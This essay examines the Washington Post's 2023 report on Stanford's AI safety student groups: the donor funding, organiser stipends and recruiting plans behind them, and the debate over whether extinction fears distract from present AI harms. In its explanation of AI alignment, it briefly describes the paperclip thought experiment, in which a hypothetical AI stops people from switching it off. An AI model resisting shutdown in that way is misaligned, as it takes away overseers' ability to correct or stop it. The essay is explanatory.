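# The Washington Post's 2023 report on Stanford and the "AI apocalypse"

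## What the Washington Post reported in July 2023

On 5 July 2023 the Washington Post published a report by Nitasha Tiku on university students who had come to fear that advanced artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity. *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the headline as "How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse". The subtitle began "A billionaire-backed movement is recruiting college students to fight killer AI". The Anchorage Daily News reprinted the article in full. Tiku's central claim was that wealthy technology donors had helped bring this fear from the margins of their industry into the mainstream, and were now paying to recruit students who would prioritize fighting rogue AI over other causes.

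Three points in the article are disputed. The first is whether donors' money and organised recruiting produced the students' concern, or only helped students who were already concerned for good reasons. The second is whether focusing on extinction takes attention and resources away from the harms AI already causes. The third is whether the movement's claims have scientific standing, and so whether Tiku's sceptical treatment of them was fair.

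### The ideas behind the article

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A collapse that left survivors would count if they could never recover from it. Steve Luby, a Stanford professor of medicine and one of the main figures in Tiku's report, described such a case in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020), in which people would "lose all our scientific understanding, all our art" and end up largely illiterate. He thought Covid-19, then in its first months, fell well short of that standard.

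AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems act as their designers or users intend. Tiku described it as embedding human ethics into AI systems, which is a somewhat different task, since a system that does what its user intends could still act unethically if the user wants it to.

The best-known illustration of the problem is a thought experiment about paper clips. Suppose someone builds a very capable AI and gives it the sole goal of making as many paper clips as possible. It acquires more metal and energy so that it can make more clips, and it prevents people from switching it off because that would mean fewer clips. Humanity dies because the machine uses everything people need to live to make clips. The story requires only that the AI have great ability and a goal that leaves out most of what people care about, so the AI doesn't have to be conscious or hate anyone.

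In Tiku's article, "AI safety" means work to prevent catastrophes of this kind, and she used the phrase almost interchangeably with "AI alignment". Engineers and philosophers often use it more broadly. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defends a definition that covers any work to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, which would include harm from biased algorithms and misinformation, and points out that much of the field's technical research concerns present systems as much as future ones. Both senses were already in use at Stanford, which had a Center for AI Safety before the students in the article organised. Gabriel Mukobi, who founded the student group, chose the word "alignment" partly to distinguish the two.

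AI ethics is research and advocacy focused on harms that AI systems cause now. Tiku's examples were racist algorithms used in mortgage decisions and models that copy artists' work without payment. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) lists ethics researchers' priorities as fairness, accountability, transparency and immediate social impacts, and safety researchers' priorities as robustness, alignment and long-term existential risk. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) distinguishes the two groups mostly by timing, as ethics researchers have dealt with injustice and tangible harm while safety researchers have tried to anticipate what more capable systems might do.

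Many of AI safety's early funders and recruits came from effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and effort. They often reason in expected values, multiplying the good an outcome would do by the chance of bringing it about. By this reasoning, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million saves an expected 8,000 lives if only the 8 billion people alive today count, or 8 million if including future people makes the total a thousand times larger.

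Longtermism is the view that those future people should weigh heavily in what we do now. Tiku described it more harshly, as an idea promoted by "extreme practitioners" of EA, who put people living perhaps millions of years from now, possibly in digital form, ahead of present suffering. A person can hold the first view without the second. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a few decades doesn't need either view to worry about it, because most people alive today would be among those at risk.

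According to Tiku, EA began by persuading graduates in rich countries to take well-paid jobs and donate to causes such as mosquito nets against malaria. Over time, global poverty became less of a priority for the movement, and rogue AI became one of its higher priorities.

### The setting in 2023

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, seven months before the article appeared. In March 2023 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the deep learning methods behind modern AI, signed an open letter urging the industry to pause. In May Geoffrey Hinton, another deep learning pioneer, left Google to warn about where the technology was heading. Tiku linked the students' confidence to these events. After Hinton's departure, Mukobi heard people discussing AI safety in the halls of Stanford's computer science building, and he thought it might become a dinner-table subject by the end of the year.

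EA, the movement that had done most to promote concern about AI, was in trouble just as that concern was reaching a wider audience. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed in November 2022, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors. In January 2023, a decades-old message surfaced in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made racist claims about intelligence and used a slur. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) was essential reading in EA circles. The Stanford student group stopped giving away copies of it. Mukobi, who identifies as biracial, told Tiku that he saw the message as Bostrom's failure and not the movement's.

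### The class on human extinction

Tiku began with Paul Edwards, a Stanford fellow who had spent decades studying nuclear war and climate change and who considers himself "an apocalypse guy". She wrote that he jumped at the chance in 2018 to help develop a first-year class on preventing human extinction with Luby, an epidemiologist. The Stanford Daily's *THINK 65 examines paths to human extinction* (2020) dates the start slightly earlier, reporting that Luby wrote to Edwards in the summer of 2017, that Edwards agreed within half an hour, and that they first taught the class in spring 2019. They had expected about 40 students and got almost 100, according to Stanford News' *Stanford course on human extinction and cognitive biases strikes a chord* (2020).

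The class dealt with pandemics, climate change, nuclear war and AI. Edwards expected students to worry about AI surveillance, misinformation and weapons that kill without a human decision, problems he calls "ultraserious". Tiku wrote that Edwards soon discovered some students cared more about "a purely hypothetical risk" that AI could become as smart as humans and destroy them.

By the second year, at least, students could get that idea from the course itself. In their syllabus for that spring, *Preventing Human Extinction*, Edwards and Luby (2020) assigned two required texts, one of which was *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark's book on advanced AI. Luby's lecture of 4 May started with the risks of narrow AI, with readings on killer robots and China's ambitions, and went on to the prospects for general intelligence. His lecture of 11 May was entirely about superintelligence, meaning AI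 far beyond human ability. It covered possible outcomes, common myths, and how little chance people would have to learn from experience with it. The syllabus does not show what the students of 2019 believed when they arrived. But Tiku opened by contrasting a professor worried about real dangers with students drawn to an imaginary one, and that contrast looks less sharp given that the professor had helped to set this reading list.

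The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) grew out of the class. It started on 15 May 2020 as an alliance of three Stanford programmes and the local effective altruism community, led by Luby and Edwards. Luby told The Stanford Daily that interest in the class had surprised them, and that someone from effective altruism then contacted them, as did Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

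Tiku wrote that Open Philanthropy gave Luby and Edwards more than $1.5 million to launch SERI. The sum is correct, but "launch" is imprecise. Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* (2021), a notice from the couple's foundation, dates the $1.5 million grant to January 2021, eight months after the launch, and describes it as funding to expand Luby and Edwards's existing work. Open Philanthropy had also given some support in December 2019.

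Readers of the article could also conclude that the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) is mainly an AI organisation. Tiku wrote that it supports student research in AI safety, hosts an annual conference and sponsors an AI safety club, but she did not name its other subjects. When SERI began, students applying for its summer projects proposed work on nuclear policy, bioengineering and, most of all, climate change. It has continued to cover a wide range of subjects, and for its 2026 symposium it planned sessions on biodefence, energy and weapons of mass destruction as well as AI.

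### Donors, critics and campuses

Tiku then described the movement's funders and critics. She put Open Philanthropy's spending at nearly half a billion dollars, and named Elon Musk, Bankman-Fried, Skype founder Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform ethereum, as other funders.

Tiku quoted Timnit Gebru, a critic of the movement who used to co-lead Google's Ethical AI team, as saying "The conversation is just hijacked." Tiku wrote that Gebru and other AI ethicists say the movement draws attention away from existing harms. The article also briefly mentioned the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a different kind of sceptic who wants AI to advance faster and thinks talk of doom will hold it back.

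Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, responded to the ethicists by agreeing that harms such as algorithmic racism deserve a robust response, but said they and the catastrophic risks both come from AI systems that do not behave as their programmers intend. He said Open Philanthropy had focused on the theoretical risks partly because others neglected them as speculative, and compared this with its work on pandemics before the coronavirus.

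Tiku counted AI safety groups on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe, including Harvard, MIT, Georgia Tech, Columbia and New York University. All of the groups had formed in the previous year and a half. Earlier in the article she wrote that Open Philanthropy had helped support "dozens" of such clubs in the past year, so the count is best taken as approximate. The clubs teach students machine learning and help them find jobs at AI companies or safety nonprofits. People in the movement call this field-building, meaning spending and organising to bring more people into a line of work.

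### Gabriel Mukobi and Stanford AI Alignment

Tiku followed Mukobi more closely than any other student. He was 23 and had graduated from Stanford in June 2023. He was a second-year student on a gap year during the pandemic when he first heard that AI could end humanity, and he found it hard to believe. His cause then was animal welfare. He promoted meat alternatives and wanted to end animal agriculture. He joined Stanford's EA club, and by 2022 AI had progressed so quickly that the warnings seemed prescient to him.

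That summer Mukobi announced Stanford AI Alignment (SAIA) in a blog post, *The Tree of Life*, which laid out a plan for recruiting students. According to the post, the organisers of Stanford's EA club had been running more and more events about AI. These drew students the organisers had never met, but some existing members complained that the club seemed to be only about AI. So in spring 2022 the organisers split off a group for AI, which could also reach students who had no interest in EA. SAIA still describes its mission in terms of careers, community-building and research.

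SAIA ran a student-led seminar for course credit, which Mukobi advertised by email across campus. By the time of the article, 100 students had completed its introductory and intermediate discussions. Mukobi hoped to make Stanford a hub for the subject, though he thought it lagged behind UC Berkeley, where younger professors were already doing alignment research. When Tiku told him some people found the movement cultish, he said he understood the concern.

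Alongside Mukobi's story, Tiku described the culture of the groups. Members read alignment papers together and compare their "P(doom)", a personal estimate of the probability that advanced AI will end badly. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at Princeton, attributed the movement's influence to social structures built around exchanging ideas. Edwards complained that the movement's online forums cut out the academic world.

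### Where Luby and Edwards ended up

Both teachers had changed their views by the end of the article, but they reached different conclusions. Tiku wrote that Luby "seems to find these arguments persuasive". He had rearranged his lessons on AI so that students would see the risks as imminent, and he said that nobody needs to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to have genuine concerns. Edwards still thought climate change was a bigger threat than rogue AI. Asked whether AI could take over all the computers it would need to end humanity, he answered "Not happening", and he expected humans to stay in the loop for another 20 or 30 years. But ChatGPT and the rush of new models had convinced him that there should be room to think about AI safety.

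Tiku closed with news from Edwards that a new postdoctoral fellow would soon teach a class on alignment in Stanford's computer science department. He said it would be "a regular Stanford class", not one run by students or outside experts.

She did not name the fellow, but the description fits Max Lamparth, who received his doctorate in August 2023 and held a postdoctoral position partly at SERI. Stanford University's *Max Lamparth* credits him with creating the course "Introduction to AI Safety" and lists Luby and Edwards among his advisers. If he is the right person, the regular class also came partly from the donor-funded initiative. Founders Pledge's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, a charity recommendation from SERI's early years, says that SERI hoped to add a postdoctoral fellow and coursework on unaligned AI, among other things.

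The course is now well established, and its topics do not fall clearly under either safety or ethics. Stanford University's (2025) autumn schedule for the course includes sessions on the effects of training data, AI and mental health, and how people could supervise AI systems more advanced than today's. Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Courses* also lists the extinction class under a new number, with Edwards and Luby still teaching it.

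## How the student groups were funded and recruited

Tiku's case that rich donors were recruiting students rests mostly on a few dollar figures about Open Philanthropy and on the plan Mukobi published in 2022. Aaron Gertler, who worked for Open Philanthropy, responded to the figures the day after the article appeared, in the forum thread *Washington Post article about EA university groups*. He thanked Tiku for letting the organisation comment on several points before publication. His corrections were about what her numbers covered, and he did not call any of them false.

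### The half a billion dollars

Tiku wrote that Open Philanthropy's half a billion dollars went toward "a pipeline of talent" to fight rogue AI. The projects she listed included think tanks, YouTube channels, prize competitions, research funding and a new fellowship for student leaders. She traced the strategy to 2016, when the foundation began to prioritise existential risk from AI. By her account, it then set out to train young people to join top companies and push for change from the inside.

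Gertler accepted the $500 million figure as the foundation's total AI spending over eight years, if its grants for effective altruism and existential risk are counted as partly AI spending. Under 5% of that, or less than $25 million, had gone to student activities such as groups and courses, which is at most about $3 million a year. Tiku's figure was accurate, but the article's subtitle was about recruiting college students, so a reader could easily assume that most of the money had gone to campuses.

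Only part of that $25 million can have reached the people running clubs. Open Philanthropy's tally, last updated in April 2024, shows that members of its University Organizer Fellowship had received about $5.9 million since 2022. The tally includes organisers of effective altruism and rationality groups as well as AI safety groups. It lists more than 100 universities and cities, which averages roughly $50,000 per place over a little more than two years.

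### What organisers earned

Tiku reported that undergraduate leaders could earn up to $80,000 a year, plus $14,500 towards health insurance, and that their groups could get up to $100,000 a year for expenses. Open Philanthropy's published terms for the fellowship offered American undergraduates $45,000 to $80,000 for full-time work, and proportionally less for part-time work. Only full-time fellows got the health insurance money, which was $14,050 according to the terms. Gertler said a student might get $80,000 by taking a gap year to organise full-time in an expensive city, but that most grants were much lower.

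Open Philanthropy said on a later version of the page that most of its grants went to people working 15 hours a week or less. A student working 15 hours a week for 30 weeks of term would work 450 hours. The original range is equivalent to $22.50 to $40 an hour if full-time work means 2,000 hours a year, so that student would earn about $10,000 to $18,000. At the later page's rate for part-time undergraduates, $21 to $27 an hour, the student would earn about $9,500 to $12,000. Full-time organisers on the later terms started at $5,500 to $7,000 a month, or $66,000 to $84,000 a year. So $80,000 was a realistic sum for a full-time organiser, but at least four times what a student organising alongside a degree would normally get.

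The $100,000 for expenses is less typical. Gertler said nearly all the groups had much lower budgets, and the fellowship's terms gave a common range of $2,000 to $40,000. He cited one American organiser's budget as typical, with about $2,800 for food at events, $1,500 for books and other reading, $200 for digital services and $3,000 for an annual retreat, for a total of about $7,500. Tiku's figure may have come from Open Philanthropy's *Century Fellowship*, a separate and more selective award that automatically offered fellows supporting student groups $100,000 a year for group expenses.

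Even the typical sums were unusual, because most students who run clubs are unpaid. Asya Bergal and Claire Zabel explained Open Philanthropy's reasons for the funding when the programme began in 2022. Bergal reported that they had offered funding to 47 of the 78 organisers they had evaluated directly. Zabel cited a survey of people working on the projects the foundation valued most. These people gave local groups, mostly student groups, 6 to 7% of the credit they assigned to effective altruism and related sources for their choice of career. Zabel considered the resulting work so valuable that small improvements were worth paying for. If raising an organiser's pay from $20 to $35 an hour made a very strong group five percentage points more likely, she was fairly confident that the raise would be worth the money, leaving other risks aside.

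Zabel also foresaw that the payments might be "bad optics". She said the foundation generally preferred to explain its unconventional choices rather than drop good ideas for fear of disapproval.

### Mukobi's plan

Mukobi assumed that AI alignment was short of talented people, and that many suitable students weren't working on it simply because they had never come across it. His plan had four phases, which he drew as the parts of a tree.

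1. **Talent pool (the soil).** Organisers would email lists across the university, write to established student groups and ask professors for a few minutes at the start of their classes. Students who came to the first meeting would get free food and books, a short talk, a group discussion and a sign-up form.
2. **Funnel (the roots).** Students would join reading groups and work through a curriculum on technical alignment or AI governance. Mukobi expected a significant number to find that they didn't want to work in the field, and he didn't count this as a failure. To avoid losing promising students through boredom or forgetfulness, organisers would send reminders and have each student post a question where the others could see it.
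3. **Pipeline (the trunk).** Students who finished, were still interested and seemed promising to the organisers would become "Core Members". They would get regular one-to-one meetings, weekly working sessions and invitation-only retreats, all meant to get them a job in alignment.
4. **Network (the branches).** Former members and professionals would come back as mentors and guests, and would pass on job openings.

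Mukobi estimated that an organiser working ten hours a week could support 16 people in reading groups and five Core Members. He measured success mainly by how many students would go into alignment careers because of the group, though he also wanted to judge how good those students turned out to be and what the rest of the university thought of the group.

Tiku described the tree correctly, but she cut short the sentence she quoted from it. She quoted Mukobi as writing that to guard against "reputational hazards" the group would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". By "unaligned" he seems to have meant professors who did not think alignment was worth working on. In the full sentence, he made an exception for asking to speak at the start of their classes, and he wrote that the policy would hold only "until we can establish a more solid reputation" and perhaps until alignment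 researchers and those building more capable AI were less divided.

Without its second half, the sentence reads as a permanent policy of avoiding critics, but Mukobi had described a delay. The full version is still open to criticism, because the professors he wanted to put off engaging were among the people at Stanford best able to tell beginners what might be wrong with the argument the group would meanwhile be making to them. He also hoped to place the group under SERI or the Stanford Center for AI Safety, partly to borrow their reputation, so he wasn't avoiding the faculty altogether.

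Mukobi also wrote publicly that he wanted to reach students "without the direct EA association", because people can work on alignment without an effective altruist outlook and some good candidates might find the movement off-putting. When he advertised the seminar by email in September 2022, he mentioned neither effective altruism nor longtermism. Zabel had published a similar argument for funding AI safety groups separately. She wrote that most people already think human extinction would be terrible, "no fancy philosophy needed". She added that such groups might avoid some image problems, because people associate AI with the highly paid technology industry and would find it less odd that the organisers were paid.

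On 15 June 2023, about three weeks before the article came out, Mukobi wrote in a note at the top of his post that SAIA had finished its first academic year and had "diverged significantly from some of the plans". He didn't specify which ones. Tiku left the note out. The post is good evidence of what Mukobi intended in 2022, but less so of what the group later did.

### Manipulation or ordinary recruiting

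*University EA groups need fixing*, by a former president of Columbia's effective altruism club, makes the most detailed case that this kind of recruiting is manipulative. Three months after he got involved, the movement flew him to San Francisco for a conference and a retreat. Almost everyone he met at the retreat told him AI safety was the most important cause, and he went home believing it, but he later decided he had been "duped".

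He thought retreats had this effect for fairly mundane reasons. Newcomers are reluctant to disagree because they are in an unfamiliar place with people they want to impress. They hear confident claims on subjects they know little about, and the schedule leaves no time to look up the counterarguments. He found that people afterwards rewarded him socially for prioritising AI safety and expected him to justify his doubts once he had them. One person who replied had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran similarly intense workshops, and thought the method was inherently risky. That person said the center had used it to teach ways of thinking, and had kept the case for AI safety out of the workshops.

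His own experience as a recruiter suggests otherwise. He ran a retreat for newcomers from four universities and, by his account, didn't convince any of them to take effective altruism seriously. He also suspected that he was overestimating the influence of group leaders, since the people who became most involved tended to have similar views already. And he was describing effective altruism groups, where students who had come to learn about doing good in general were steered towards AI, whereas students who sign up for an AI safety seminar at least know the subject in advance.

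Most of what Mukobi proposed is common in student clubs, including free food, mass emails, reading groups and help from former members. A student who loses interest can stop coming. He also published the whole plan, which suggests it didn't depend on deceiving people. I think the recruiting starts to become questionable somewhere around the retreats.

The invitation-only retreats in his plan could have had the effects the Columbia organiser described, whereas a weekly discussion on campus gives students time to read opposing views. Measuring success by students' careers also gave organisers a reason to prefer students who agreed with them over those who had thought hard and disagreed.

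### The end of undergraduate stipends

The Columbia organiser called his own pay "outrageous" and said it hadn't made him take the role more seriously. He suggested paying only students who needed the money, or cutting the rate to about $15 an hour. In December 2024, *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding* (Rose, 2024) announced that Open Philanthropy would offer no new stipends to undergraduate organisers after that month. It would still pay for AI safety groups' expenses, for graduate student organisers and for non-students who organised full-time. Effective altruism groups would have to apply to the Centre for Effective Altruism instead.

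Eli Rose, who worked on these grants, called the decision difficult. In Open Philanthropy's surveys, organisers said on average that stipends made them more motivated and effective and increased their hours, and some could not have organised without the money. But organisers also reported that other students often took a mildly to moderately negative view of the payments, or that they themselves were reluctant to mention being paid. Rose thought it better if students who had unconventional ideas to explain did not also have to defend their pay. The announcement doesn't mention Tiku's article. Rose cited the surveys and the rarity of such pay in other student groups as evidence.

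Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, objected that Open Philanthropy was wasting money by choosing less cost-effective grants to look frugal. He also thought this would make organisers' jobs harder. They could previously have said that they were paid because it was cost-effective, but would now have to explain that their funder had compromised on the club's own principles because people found those principles weird. Another commenter advised reading his objections in the context of a wider conflict between Lightcone and Good Ventures, which seemed to have stopped funding Lightcone.

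Zach Stein-Perlman replied that the objection was circular. He argued that Open Philanthropy would be compromising its principles only if it believed the change did less good overall, and that it evidently believed the change did more good once it had counted the effects on reputation. Habryka answered that the same reasoning could excuse telling people almost anything if it led them to act better.

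Another commenter, David T, questioned whether the stipends had been cost-effective. Paid organisers did more work than unpaid ones, but that doesn't show that the extra work was worth the money. This seems the stronger reply, because an organiser's main job is to attract other students, so a calculation of cost-effectiveness should count any students the pay puts off. A fifth commenter, Jason, wanted an exception for students in financial need, at normal campus wages, because otherwise richer students would find it easier to get the experience that leads to jobs in the field.

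### Kairos and the $50 million

In July 2025 Open Philanthropy closed its university group programme and passed most of its AI safety groups to Kairos, a nonprofit founded in 2024. *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) presented the replacement, which combines money with mentoring from experienced organisers. Kairos said it would fund groups at about the same level as before, but most would now get a card with a spending limit instead of money paid into an organiser's bank account. Undergraduate organisers still receive no stipend and can apply only for group expenses, while graduate students can also apply for pay, according to *Pathfinder Fellowship 2026 for Students* (Ogar, 2026).

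The programme has still grown quickly. Kairos counted 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries in autumn 2025, and Kairos (2026) later said it had gone from 15 organisers per semester to more than 100. The fellow and organiser figures count people, and several can come from one university, so they can't be compared directly with the 20 or so campuses in Tiku's article. The United States still has room for more groups. According to the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, only 37 of the top 100 American universities had one. In *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, Chin and Rodskog (2026) launched a Kairos-funded project to find students who could start new groups.

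Kairos gave its figure for organisers in a post published between the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and early September. The post mainly announced that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had given Kairos $50 million for two years. That averages $25 million a year, as much as Gertler's upper limit for all student activities over the previous eight years. But the new money isn't only for students. It also pays for a large research training programme called SPAR, workshops for people in mid-career, a residency and an incubator for new organisations.

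Kairos identified around 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after one of its programmes, and believed it had been the main influence on a large fraction of them. This is a recruiter's estimate of its own effect, and some of the 80 would probably have entered the field anyway. Kairos also reported that applications to SPAR had risen from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, and that many applicants cited recent events, such as the Hugging Face break-in or Anthropic's model Claude Mythos. Donors paid for the places, but their funding doesn't explain the applications prompted by these events.

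One commenter on the post worried about where the recruits would end up, because if a shortage of safety researchers is what limits AI companies, training more of them could let the companies build dangerous systems faster. In 2022, Mukobi had considered the related risk that some of his students would go on to make AI more capable. He argued that the group would be worthwhile even if as many students did this as became safety researchers, because far fewer people worked on safety and each additional one mattered more. His argument assumes that safety research mainly reduces danger, which the commenter was questioning.

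### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

By late 2025, people who wanted less regulation of AI were also using the argument about donors. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. According to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. She traced much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried, all of whom Tiku had also named. Weiss-Blatt put their combined spending at more than $1 billion, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest donor, and concluded that the movement was "a top down one".

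Sacks called this "propaganda money". As evidence of its effect, he cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The polling does not show what caused that difference. Like Tiku's half a billion, the $1 billion covers efforts to study or reduce the risk, including technical research, and not just attempts to persuade the public.

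A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy told Fortune that AI had enormous potential to speed up science and economic growth but also posed "some unprecedented risks", and that the foundation supported nonpartisan work to manage them. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out that most people's fears about AI concern cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the fears these donors pay to spread. He also said that some wealthy people agreeing that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". The funding helps explain how many student groups there are and what they can afford, but whether their members' fears are justified depends on the arguments about AI.

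## Whether concern about extinction crowds out work on present harms

Timnit Gebru told Tiku that the conversation was "just hijacked", a case she had made seven months earlier in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022), an essay for Wired. She argued that a few billionaires had steered AI research by paying for work on a hypothetical apocalypse, because "research priorities follow the funding". One of her examples was a safety workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund was sponsoring the workshop, which advertised $100,000 in best-paper awards, more than Gebru had seen in any academic discipline. She also pointed to recruiting on campuses, including Stanford.

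Gebru also argued in her essay that OpenAI's attempt to build a beneficial AI had set off a race to release ever larger models, which spread bias and disinformation. Some of the same donors had put money into OpenAI and Anthropic. If she is right, money given in the name of safety has caused present harms as well as competing with work on them.

Blake Richards and three co-authors described how the two concerns might compete in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, which Noema published in July 2023. People and institutions have limited attention, and people tend to direct theirs where others do, so public discussion tends to focus on one subject. If a legislative committee holds its only AI hearing on rogue machines, it can't use that hearing to examine mortgage algorithms, and the reporters there will probably write about rogue machines too.

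The ethicists also object that talk of rogue AI misplaces the blame. In March 2023 Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, responded to the open letter calling for a pause with *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR. They traced AI's harms to "the acts of people and corporations" and asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, went further, telling people that "AI bros" shout about a monster to distract everyone from practices such as data theft, as quoted by Goudarzi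 (2023) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Unlike Gebru's argument, which could be true even if every donor were sincere, Bender's depends on companies' motives.

Marc Andreessen complains that talk of extinction will slow AI down, which is nearly the opposite of the ethicists' complaint that it crowds out work on present harms. If worry about extinction led governments to regulate AI more strictly, including its present uses, that would support his view and count against theirs.

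### Open Philanthropy's replies

Mike Levine's argument that both kinds of harm have the same cause works fairly well for mortgages. A lender may only want to predict who will repay, but end up with a model that has learned to discriminate because it was trained on old lending records. The argument doesn't work for Tiku's other example, the copying of artists' work, because a company that trains a model on paintings it hasn't paid for is getting what it wanted. The same is true of a police force with an accurate facial recognition system, or a man who makes fake pornography of a colleague with an image generator that follows his instructions. Making such systems follow instructions more reliably could make the harm worse.

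Some extinction scenarios don't fit Levine's description either. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) distinguish the danger of AI pursuing its own goals from the danger of accidents and misuse, such as someone using AI to design a biological weapon. In cases of misuse, the system may be doing exactly what its user asked.

Aaron Gertler made the more modest point on the forum that some of the same guardrails may work for both kinds of harm. An essay in TIME gives the example of outside audits, which have already exposed bias in facial recognition and could also catch a system that was evading human control. But an audit doesn't pay an artist or raise the wages of people who label training data. Swoboda and colleagues, who mostly reject the distraction claim, concede there may be some trade-offs. Someone worried about bias might prioritize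 cleaning the training data, while someone worried about extinction might think this would achieve little.

Gertler also compared AI with climate change, saying that people don't see concern about large-scale sea level rise as a distraction from today's extreme weather. Climate researchers have argued about a similar question. After Luke Kemp and colleagues called for more research on catastrophic warming, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, replied that scientific and public discussion already overemphasised catastrophe. Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022), in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, agreed that the research was needed but feared it could make people hopeless and even lead to inaction. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Bhowmik et al*, answered that studying extreme risks and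 taking democratic climate action were "not in tension".

Those critics were worried about exaggeration and despair, which is a different complaint from Gebru's. The bigger problem with the comparison is that cutting emissions helps with both moderate and extreme climate damage, while AI has no single remedy that does as much for both camps. Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and discloses that he is closer to the safety camp, raised another doubt in *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He observed that very few people care about present climate damage while dismissing the more speculative kind. Many people do take that position on AI, so more of them will complain about where attention goes.

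### Public concern

The distraction claim can mean that worry about extinction reduces public concern about present harms, government attention to them, funding to address them, or the number of students who go on to work on them. Any of these could be true without the others.

The best evidence is about public concern. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans recruited in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, and nobody took part twice.

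Each experiment had four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening texts, about AI as a catastrophic threat. A second read about harms AI causes now, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. The second experiment added separate questions about how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how significant their impact would be, because the researchers had realised that "capability" might mix the two.

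The table gives the effects of the catastrophic headlines. The adjusted p-values account for the many hypotheses tested, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
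| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading about catastrophe made people somewhat more worried about it. In the first experiment, it also made them think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm, which is the opposite of distraction. The only result that suggested distraction was a 0.42-point fall in the perceived impact of immediate harms. The fall narrowly missed significance after adjustment and did not recur in the larger third experiment, but that experiment had no British participants, so it could not test whether the fall was real in Britain. Participants in the third experiment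 also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

These results make it hard to maintain that a few alarming headlines stop people caring about bias or lost jobs. They are weaker evidence about the effect of months of news coverage. Participants rated each kind of harm separately, so they could raise one score without lowering another, whereas a newspaper editor with one free slot has to choose between stories. The first two experiments also asked participants to rank risks, which is closer to making them choose, but Hoes and Gilardi based their published test of distraction on the separate ratings. Hoes suitably limited her claim in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" coming at the expense of attention to present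 problems.

Psychologists have a similar hypothesis that people have a "finite pool" of worry. In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (2021), Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed 1,858 British residents before the pandemic and again in June 2020, and found little sign that their concern about climate change had fallen. But *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review, cites some evidence that climate worry and online discussion of climate change declined during the pandemic, and calls the evidence for the hypothesis mixed.

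Grunewald had looked for the same effect in Google searches. After worry about extinction reached the news in spring 2023, people searched for most ethics topics, researchers and organisations as often as before or more often. Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan, all prominent critics, gained Twitter followers unusually fast around that time.

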